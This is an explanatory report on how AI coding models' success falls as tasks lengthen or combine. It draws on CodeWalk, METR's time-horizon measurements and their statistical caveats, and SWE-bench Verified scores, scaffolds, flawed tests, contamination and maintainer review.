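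The worked example recovered 8.6 of the 21.4 points that o1-mini lost on HumanEval Pro, but only 2.4 of GPT-4o's 15.2. On MBPP Pro it recovered about half of o1-mini's loss and nearly 60% of GPT-4o's. One example can't teach a model much about programming, so a large part of the loss must have come from the unfamiliar form of the request. The errors support this. The most common fault, other than wrong answers, was code that used an undefined name, which happens when a model calls the first function but leaves it out of the reply. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step also reduced these errors and raised its HumanEval Pro score to 78.0%.

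If a request involves several functions that depend on each other, the user can prevent some of the failures by including a short example of a complete answer.

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 57 BigCodeBench problems of medium difficulty. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.9% to 52.6%, a difference of only seven problems, but in the same direction as the earlier result.

When a model builds on its own code, it also has to work with any mistakes it made earlier. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark in which AI systems fix a series of bugs in the same project. The systems fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes.

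### Newer models on linked problems

Stronger models still lose accuracy when problems are combined. *CODEWALK* (Fang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for turning existing coding problems into larger ones and uses it to test three models. They are GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's recommended replacement for o1 but no longer its strongest model; Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot; and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

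CodeWalk links existing problems that could affect each other. Two bugs are linked if their original fixes changed the same file, and two functions are linked if the output of one can serve as the input of the other. To build a task from N problems, the program starts with a random problem, repeatedly adds one linked to a problem already chosen, and merges all N into one piece of code. It does this without a language model, and raising N produces harder tasks from the same problems.

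CodeWalk checks that each merged task can be solved and still contains all of its original problems. For bug repair, it starts from a version of the project that is older than all the fixes and checks that the tests for each bug fail. It then applies the original developers' fixes together and checks that every test passes. Only 11% of the candidate groups of three bugs passed these checks, and there were too few larger groups to test.

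The table shows the two kinds of task that ask models to write something. The final column is the N = 1 score cubed.

| Task | Model | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | Independence baseline for N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Bug repair | Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | 55.1% |
| Bug repair | Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 83.1% |
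| Proof completion | Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 67.9% |
| Proof completion | Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

The steepest fall, from 94% to 35%, is GPT-5.6 Sol's on proof completion, a specialised task. The model must add mathematical statements to working Rust functions so that a checking program called Verus can prove the code correct. When functions form a chain, the statement about each one must also be strong enough to support the next, so a statement that is adequate for a function on its own can be too weak for the chain. Kimi K3 held up much better at N = 3, but no model completed a single chain of ten.

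Bug repair is closer to what most programmers do, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined more gradually on it. The model fixed every bug it was given alone and 78.6% of the groups of three, so its success rate fell below 80% at about three bugs. The prompt listed the failing tests but did not describe the bugs or give their number, so the model had to work out which failures came from the same bug. Users might get better results by describing each bug separately.

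Fang and colleagues argue that the bugs interfere with one another, because an edit for one can disturb code that another depends on. To test this, they looked for failed groups in which the model had solved every bug separately. Such groups accounted for all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, 39% of Kimi K3's and 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every bug separately, so any group it failed was bound to count as interference. The comparison with the baseline is firmer evidence that groups are harder than their parts, but it can't distinguish the effect of clashing edits from the extra work of finding several causes at once.

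Fixed limits on each attempt may also account for some of the decline. Each bug-repair attempt was capped at 100 steps, 25 minutes or $1.50, whether the task had one bug or three. In proof completion, models got at most ten rounds of corrections, and GPT-5.6 Sol used all ten on every proof it failed at N = 2 and N = 3.

The independence baseline is less useful for the other two kinds of CodeWalk task. In one, the model reads a chain of functions and chooses one of seven labels for how quickly the running time grows with the input. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% for one function to 35.0% for ten, while the baseline predicts about 2%. Its accuracy stayed above the baseline because the model gives only one label for the whole chain, and a mistake about one function doesn't always change that label. In the other, the model judges whether two programs always behave alike, so guessing would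 be right about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 72.3%, and nearly all of its errors at N = 10 were equivalent programs that it called different. The baseline suits tasks where every part has to be right, as in most requests for a working program.

Training on combined tasks can reduce the decline but hasn't removed it. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts at CodeWalk tasks. On bugs from projects it had not trained on, its success rate rose from 44.6% to 66.9% for one bug and from 18.3% to 52.4% for two. For three bugs it rose only from 7.4% to 12.5%, below the roughly 30% expected if the model fixed each bug at its new single-bug rate.

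## How long a task could these models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. This allows comparisons between different kinds of work, such as building a web page and writing a data script, whereas counting components or bugs can locate a failure threshold for only one kind. GPT-4o succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 5 to 9 minutes, and o1 did so on tasks that take about 39 minutes. The best public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take 27 hours.

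### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a computer can grade. Sixty-six of them take a person only seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine learning and security tasks that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research projects that take eight hours each.

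| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster |

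METR first timed people on the tasks. Most of the longer ones went to outside professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 10 minutes and another takes 40, the length is 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose this average because it predicted the models' results better than the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks they had no usable human times, so they estimated the length themselves.

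Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using a scaffold that let it run Python code and shell commands. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, with graded scores converted using a threshold based on human performance.

All task lengths refer to human time, so a six-minute horizon describes tasks that take a person six minutes, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

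### The curve and its two parameters

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are numbers that the fit chooses for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to:

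success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

To find the length at which a model succeeds with some other probability p, set this expression equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so the 80% time horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). Each time horizon is a failure threshold as defined in section 1, with difficulty measured in human time.

Suppose a model has an h of 6 minutes and, for illustration, a β of 0.86. Then (1/4)^(1/0.86) is about 0.2, so the 80% horizon is 1.2 minutes. A 12-minute task is twice as long as h, and 2^0.86 is about 1.8, so the predicted success rate is 1/2.8, or about 36%. For a 30-minute task, 5^0.86 is about 4 and the rate is 20%. The predicted success rate therefore falls from 80% to 20% as tasks become 25 times as long, which is a very gradual decline.

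The fit gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, such as the several small crossword puzzles in HCAST. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A 50% prediction is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may solve some of them every time and others never. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Retries may therefore help less than the average suggests, as with Codex's HumanEval scores.

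### The estimates for GPT-4o and the o1 models

METR first estimated GPT-4o's 50% horizon at 9.2 minutes. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running them, to Inspect, a widely used open-source alternative. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives GPT-4o's horizon for each combination of task set and software, with a confidence interval in brackets.

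| Tasks | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) |
| Revised 228 | 6 minutes (3 to 12) | 5 minutes (3 to 10) |

Changing either the tasks or the software lowered the estimate by about a third, and changing both lowered it by nearly half. The model was the same throughout, though its results vary randomly between runs. All four intervals overlap heavily, but the software probably did affect the results. When METR compared results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, while the three Claude models showed no such difference. METR concluded that the two OpenAI models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, but did not find out why.

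Kwa and colleagues put o1's horizon at 39.2 minutes. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original data, gives 22.0 minutes for o1-preview. Neither figure comes with an interval, but METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which would put o1 between roughly 20 and 80 minutes and o1-preview between roughly 11 and 44. The table also shows how often each model succeeded on the three kinds of task.

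| Model | 50% horizon | Tasks of a few seconds | HCAST | Eight-hour projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 98% | 30% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 22.0 minutes | 100% | 44% | 2% |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 100% | 54% | 7% |

The models' ranking is more reliable than their individual time horizons. They all attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised every estimate.

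The models did not all use the same scaffold, however. GPT-4o proposed one command at a time, and its scaffold ran each one. The o1 models struggled to use tools this way, so METR built different scaffolds for them. In o1's scaffold, the model wrote a plan and proposed six commands, three that followed the plan and three that ignored it. The model then scored all six twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the best average. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time getting good results from o1 and made only minor changes for GPT-4o, so part of the fourfold gap between them may come from this extra effort.

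GPT-4o also lost time by using its tools clumsily. In one run it wrote a Python script by adding each line to the file with a separate shell command. That problem wouldn't arise for someone asking for a script in a chat window, so the time horizon better reflects how GPT-4o performs as an agent than how well it writes single functions.

### How much the figures depend on METR's choices

The fit is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most probable, so each failure adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the curve. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds 0.7, while failing one with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9, about ten times as much. A few failures on very easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon and can lengthen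 the 50% horizon.

In 2026, METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The 50% horizons of other models barely moved, because the suite had plenty of tasks too long for them, and those tasks held the far end of their curves in place.

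For GPT-4o, the problem mainly affects the 80% horizon. The illustrative curve above predicts 98.4% success on a three-second task, close to GPT-4o's actual 98% on tasks of a few seconds. A steeper curve, with a β of 1.5, would predict 99.9% and fit poorly because GPT-4o occasionally fails such tasks. Its results on questions like "which of these files is a shell script?" therefore probably influence the estimate of how long a programming task it can finish 80% of the time. That estimate falls between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, a range with few tasks in the original suite, so it is a rough interpolation between very short tasks and much longer ones.

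METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Older models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons rose more. All the GPT-4o and o1 figures above predate the correction.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR's confidence intervals treat the times as exact, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were all slower or all faster than typical by the usual difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

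METR also drops failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. Only 286 of about 460 human attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded, and counting the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. Kwa and colleagues left them out because the bonuses rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task, so many failures came from the payment scheme and would be of little use for judging a model.

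Short tasks, including those near GPT-4o's nine-minute horizon, also take people longer than the programming alone would. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A nine-minute task may therefore contain only three or four minutes of programming. The people were also new to the code, and in a small METR test on its own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. GPT-4o will therefore probably fail on changes that would take someone who knows the project well much less than nine minutes.

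METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its January 2026 revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Small groups of tasks can have a large influence on these estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour ones, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

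The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated each one on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a limited resource that the agent can run out of. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional kind of messiness. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 kinds, and none had more than 8.

Across METR's whole suite, the time a task takes humans accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate, while the best code-complexity metric on LiveCodeBench accounted for 32% of the variation in failures. But METR's tasks take humans anywhere from seconds to many hours, and such a wide range makes a strong correlation more likely. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with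 the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks barely became harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The time-horizon estimates for GPT-4o and o1-preview all fall in that range, so a small change in a model's success rate could move its horizon by many minutes. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's horizon moved so much when METR ran it again.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

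METR's curve describes how success declines with length without explaining it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then decays exponentially, as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life:

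success = (1/2)^(t / h)

Under the independence baseline from the previous section, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because a long task is a chain of short ones that all have to succeed. A model that finishes a day's work half the time would finish two days' work a quarter of the time.

The two formulas give similar predictions for short tasks but very different ones for long tasks. Both columns use a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the METR column keeps the β of 0.86.

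| Human time | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 6 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 12 minutes | 36% | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 3% |
| 60 minutes | 12% | 0.1% |

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published results for six models and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, better for some models and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical comparison, and he called the result suggestive. If the exponential is right, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. METR estimated 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time.

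People did not fit the pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is about 0.4%. People therefore departed from the theory even more than he wrote. He suggested that they might be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

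He also pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide a constant failure rate. If a model had a half-life of 2 minutes on half of the tasks and 60 minutes on the others, its average success rate would be 35% on 30-minute tasks. Squaring that predicts 13% at 60 minutes, but the true average would be 25%, because nearly all the successes would come from the easier tasks. The failure rate would seem to fall as tasks get longer, although it stays constant within each task.

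In 2026, Hamilton fitted a curve to METR's data that allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it falls for both people and the strongest models. Ord then gave up the idea of a half-life, concluding that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rate declines during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion either. When the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or shorter (β ≤ 1), as it usually is in METR's results, two explanations fit the curve equally well. Each task could have a constant failure rate that differs from other tasks' rates, or the failure rate could rise during each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right, because each task appears at only one length.

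Repeated attempts at the same task give more information than a single attempt. If each task has its own constant failure rate, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a 6-minute task as in one attempt at a 12-minute task of the same kind. In the worked example, both attempts at the 6-minute task would succeed 36% of the time. That figure would be higher if the failure rate rose as the task went on, and lower if it fell.

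METR's data include such repeated attempts. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length for four successes in four attempts was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. Under Zhao's model, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view.

That reading also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this by asking two open reasoning models for a certain number of steps, and then for twice as many. In all four experiments, the models got the shared opening steps right less often when the request was longer. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. Similarly, o1-preview left out an error message that it had handled correctly when the page was a task by itself.

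The dispute matters to anyone deciding whether to split up a large request. If the only problem were a constant chance of error, splitting would help only by letting the user check each piece and retry the failures. Zhao's experiments suggest that the same steps can also be easier in a shorter request, but they used artificial tasks and did not include GPT-4o or o1.

### Where the measure stands in late 2026

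METR's old tasks became too easy for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because too few tasks were that long. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and researchers had estimated the length of the others.

The update of 20 November 2026 uses new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon is roughly 180 to 320 times GPT-4o's, depending on which GPT-4o estimate is used. Because the tasks have changed, this ratio only roughly indicates the gain.

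Newer models also succeed less often as tasks get longer, but the decline comes at far greater lengths. The 80% horizon is still much shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long, which would put GPT-4o's 80% horizon at about 2 minutes and o1's between 6 and 10 minutes. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below come from Ord, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that relays METR's results. The Opus 4.6 row uses METR's 2026 analysis, and its 80% figure is worked back from a published adjustment.

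| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | about 10 |

The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons seems to be widening, but some of that is probably a measurement artefact. Failures on easy tasks and noise in the human times both widen it for models whose horizons approach the longest tasks in the suite. After METR adjusted for noise, Opus 4.6's horizons were 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 6. If the ratio is also between 6 and 10 for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model could complete tasks of roughly three to four and a half hours with 80% reliability.

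The newest models do less well when a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's account of the open-ended tasks in the November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

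Horizons measured inside AI companies are much shorter as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasters' estimates of the METR horizon, extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, those estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. But the shorter internal horizons are consistent with the lower success rates that Kwa and colleagues found on messier tasks, so the horizon is probably well below the published one for programmers whose work involves unclear goals and unfamiliar code.

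## How did they perform in real code repositories?

GPT-4o fixed between 19% and 36% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of repairs to real software, and o1 fixed between 16% and 48%. The ranges are wide because the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. Both models failed nearly all the repairs that programmers expected to take more than an hour, whichever scaffold they used.

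SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of edits to that code. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and pass after a correct repair. The rest already pass and must keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else.

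OpenAI made this set from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI removed the 68% that drew a serious objection from at least one reviewer. One rejected task came from an issue about a setting that had no effect. To pass, a patch had to display a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model never saw. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the cleaned-up one.

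### Why the scores differ so much

OpenAI got its 33.2% with Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through fixed steps. The model picks out the code probably at fault and writes several candidate repairs, and the scaffold chooses one. SWE-agent and OpenHands give the model tools and let it decide at every turn whether to search, open a file, edit or run something. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, tested nine models on the same 500 tasks with adapted versions of all three scaffolds.

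| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.2% | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| o1 | 48.2% | 28.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% |

o1's best score was three times its worst. It beat GPT-4o with two of the scaffolds and lost to it with OpenHands, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. The likely reason is that o1 was bad at operating tools, as METR also found. In its system card for o1, a safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI wrote that the model did not support tools for running code or editing files, and that it used Agentless to compensate.

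OpenAI's own Agentless scores were 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1. Each model had five tries at every task, and OpenAI averaged only the tries that produced a patch. This is slightly generous, because a model that produced two patches in five tries, one of them correct, would get 50% for that task instead of 20%.

Princeton University's leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists one run each for GPT-4o's August 2024 version (29.8%), o1-mini (27.2%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.0%). GPT-4o solved 13 more tasks than o1-mini, a gap that chance could easily explain. The difference in cost is much clearer. GPT-4o's run cost $80 and o1-mini's cost $367, or about 54 cents and $2.70 per solved task.

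Even the same scaffold gives different results when different groups run it. *SWE-bench Benchmark*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, reports 27.2% for GPT-4o with SWE-agent, while ByteDance reported 18.8% for a later version of the model. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its scaffold and raised its token limits in February 2026. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. In 2024 many people used GPT-4o and o1 in a chat window, where they had to find the right files and run the code themselves.

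### Success by estimated time and number of files

OpenAI's reviewers also estimated how long each repair would take a programmer. The table uses ByteDance's Agentless results, which were the best for both models.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed | Average files changed | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 55.2% | 68.0% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 28.0% | 40.2% |
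| Over 1 hour | 45 | 55.8 | 2.0 | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Both models' success rates fell below 50% at around the 15-minute mark. Neither model reached 80% even on the quickest repairs, which changed five lines on average, so the benchmark has no time band easy enough to show where they fall below 80%. Of the 45 longest tasks, GPT-4o solved one and o1 solved four. With either of the other two scaffolds, neither model solved more than two of these tasks.

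The benchmark contains too few large changes to measure the effect of file count well. Ganhotra (2024) counted 429 tasks that change one file and 71 that change more, including only 22 that change three or more. Ganhotra (2025), in *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, gives this shortage as the main reason the benchmark may not represent real work. A score of 30% or 40% almost entirely reflects single-file repairs. *Multi-SWE-bench* found that success dropped sharply once a fix touched more than one file or exceeded 600 tokens. Longer fixes also touch more files, so either length or file count could explain the drop.

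ByteDance added 1,632 tasks in seven other languages, and both models did much worse on them. With Agentless, GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the Java tasks and 2.2% of the TypeScript ones, and o1 solved 21.1% and 5.8%. The size of the repairs can't explain the gap with Python. TypeScript repairs rated as taking under 15 minutes changed about eight lines in one or two files, yet GPT-4o solved only 3 of the 72, compared with 55% of the Python repairs with the same rating. The gap may come partly from the three scaffolds, which were originally built for Python, and from project size, since one of the TypeScript projects has more than 27,000 files. The models may also have seen many of the Python fixes in training. A failure threshold measured on Python projects can therefore be badly wrong for another language.

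### Whose hour is it?

The reviewers estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the project. Kwa and colleagues checked these estimates by giving six of the tasks to professionals who were new to the code. Four tasks rated under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. Being new to the code therefore seems to lengthen short tasks proportionally more than long ones.

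They also recalculated the models' 50% time horizons from SWE-bench results, using the curve from the previous section. They treated every task in a band as the same length, about 4 minutes for the shortest band and 30 minutes for the next.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
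| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

On SWE-bench, GPT-4o's horizon fell and o1's rose, so the gap between them grew from about fourfold to nearly ninefold. Kwa and colleagues think the SWE-bench figures are too low for the weaker models, because the newcomers they timed took about half an hour on average to finish a "4-minute" task. Correcting for this would put GPT-4o's SWE-bench horizon well above nine minutes, but four timings are weak evidence for any correction.

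METR tried a more direct comparison on five recent issues from one of its own internal repositories, which the models could not have seen in training. It split one issue into two tasks. The project's maintainers graded each solution as they would a pull request, a proposed code change that awaits their approval. A score of 0 meant that the change needed a fundamental rewrite, and 1 meant that they could merge it into the project as it was. The last two columns are averages over 5 to 12 attempts.

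| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: fix a plotting step that crashes on a missing path | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8: correct the weights in a statistical resampling step | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 minutes | no attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 0.85 |
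| Issue 10 | 20 minutes | no attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11: write simple comments in 10 files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 |

The 5-to-18-fold gap mentioned in the previous section comes from these times, and the contractor on issue 8 scored only 0.25. Maintainers' times predicted the models' results poorly. Maintainers found issue 11 the easiest, but GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never completed it in about 30 attempts. Each comment was trivial to write, but making consistent edits to ten files was difficult. Kwa and colleagues observed that contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase.

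"A one-hour task" can therefore mean different things. In METR's time horizons, it is a task that takes a skilled newcomer an hour, while in SWE-bench Verified, it takes an hour for someone with a few hours' experience of the project. At the ratios above, a maintainer would finish METR's one-hour task in 3 to 12 minutes. In maintainer time, o1's 39-minute horizon shrinks to between 2 and 8 minutes, and GPT-4o's nine-minute horizon to two at most. Programmers can compare their own work with a published horizon by estimating how long it would take a capable person who had never seen the code. The ratios come from only four short tasks, though, and probably shrink for longer ones, so dividing today's 27-hour horizons by 18 would probably give too low a figure.

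Small repairs also leave little time to save. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade one attempt. At that pace, handing a five-minute repair to a model saves time only if more than 70% of attempts succeed, not counting the time spent writing the request.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of them (59.4%).

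In 49 of those tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the issue. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests covered extra features. For example, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in one function at once, and the tests checked all three, but the model's instructions described only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

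Faults like these lower scores and make models seem to fail on less complex tasks than they really do. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. If neither model solved any of them, excluding them would raise GPT-4o's Agentless score from 36% to 43% and o1's from 48% to 58%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the models may have solved some. The faulty tasks are also ones that a stronger model often failed, so they may be concentrated among the harder tasks, which would exaggerate how steeply success falls with difficulty.

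Contamination has the opposite effect. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI did not test GPT-4o or o1 this way, but it had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. If so, their scores are too high, and they would begin to fail on simpler tasks in private code than those scores suggest. GPT-4o's results on METR's internal issues are consistent with this. It scored only 0.35, 0 and 0.02 on the three tasks that took a maintainer five minutes, though three tasks are weak evidence.

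A model can also pass an unfair test by memorising the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that wasn't in the issue but was added in a later release of the software. The same thing seems to have happened since on a larger scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, failing 15 of 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed 67 that should have been extremely hard to pass honestly. It had either seen the answers or become very good at guessing what the maintainers had done.

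### Would maintainers accept the changes?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

That figure allows for how strict reviewers are in general. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

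Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though it passed every test. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections.

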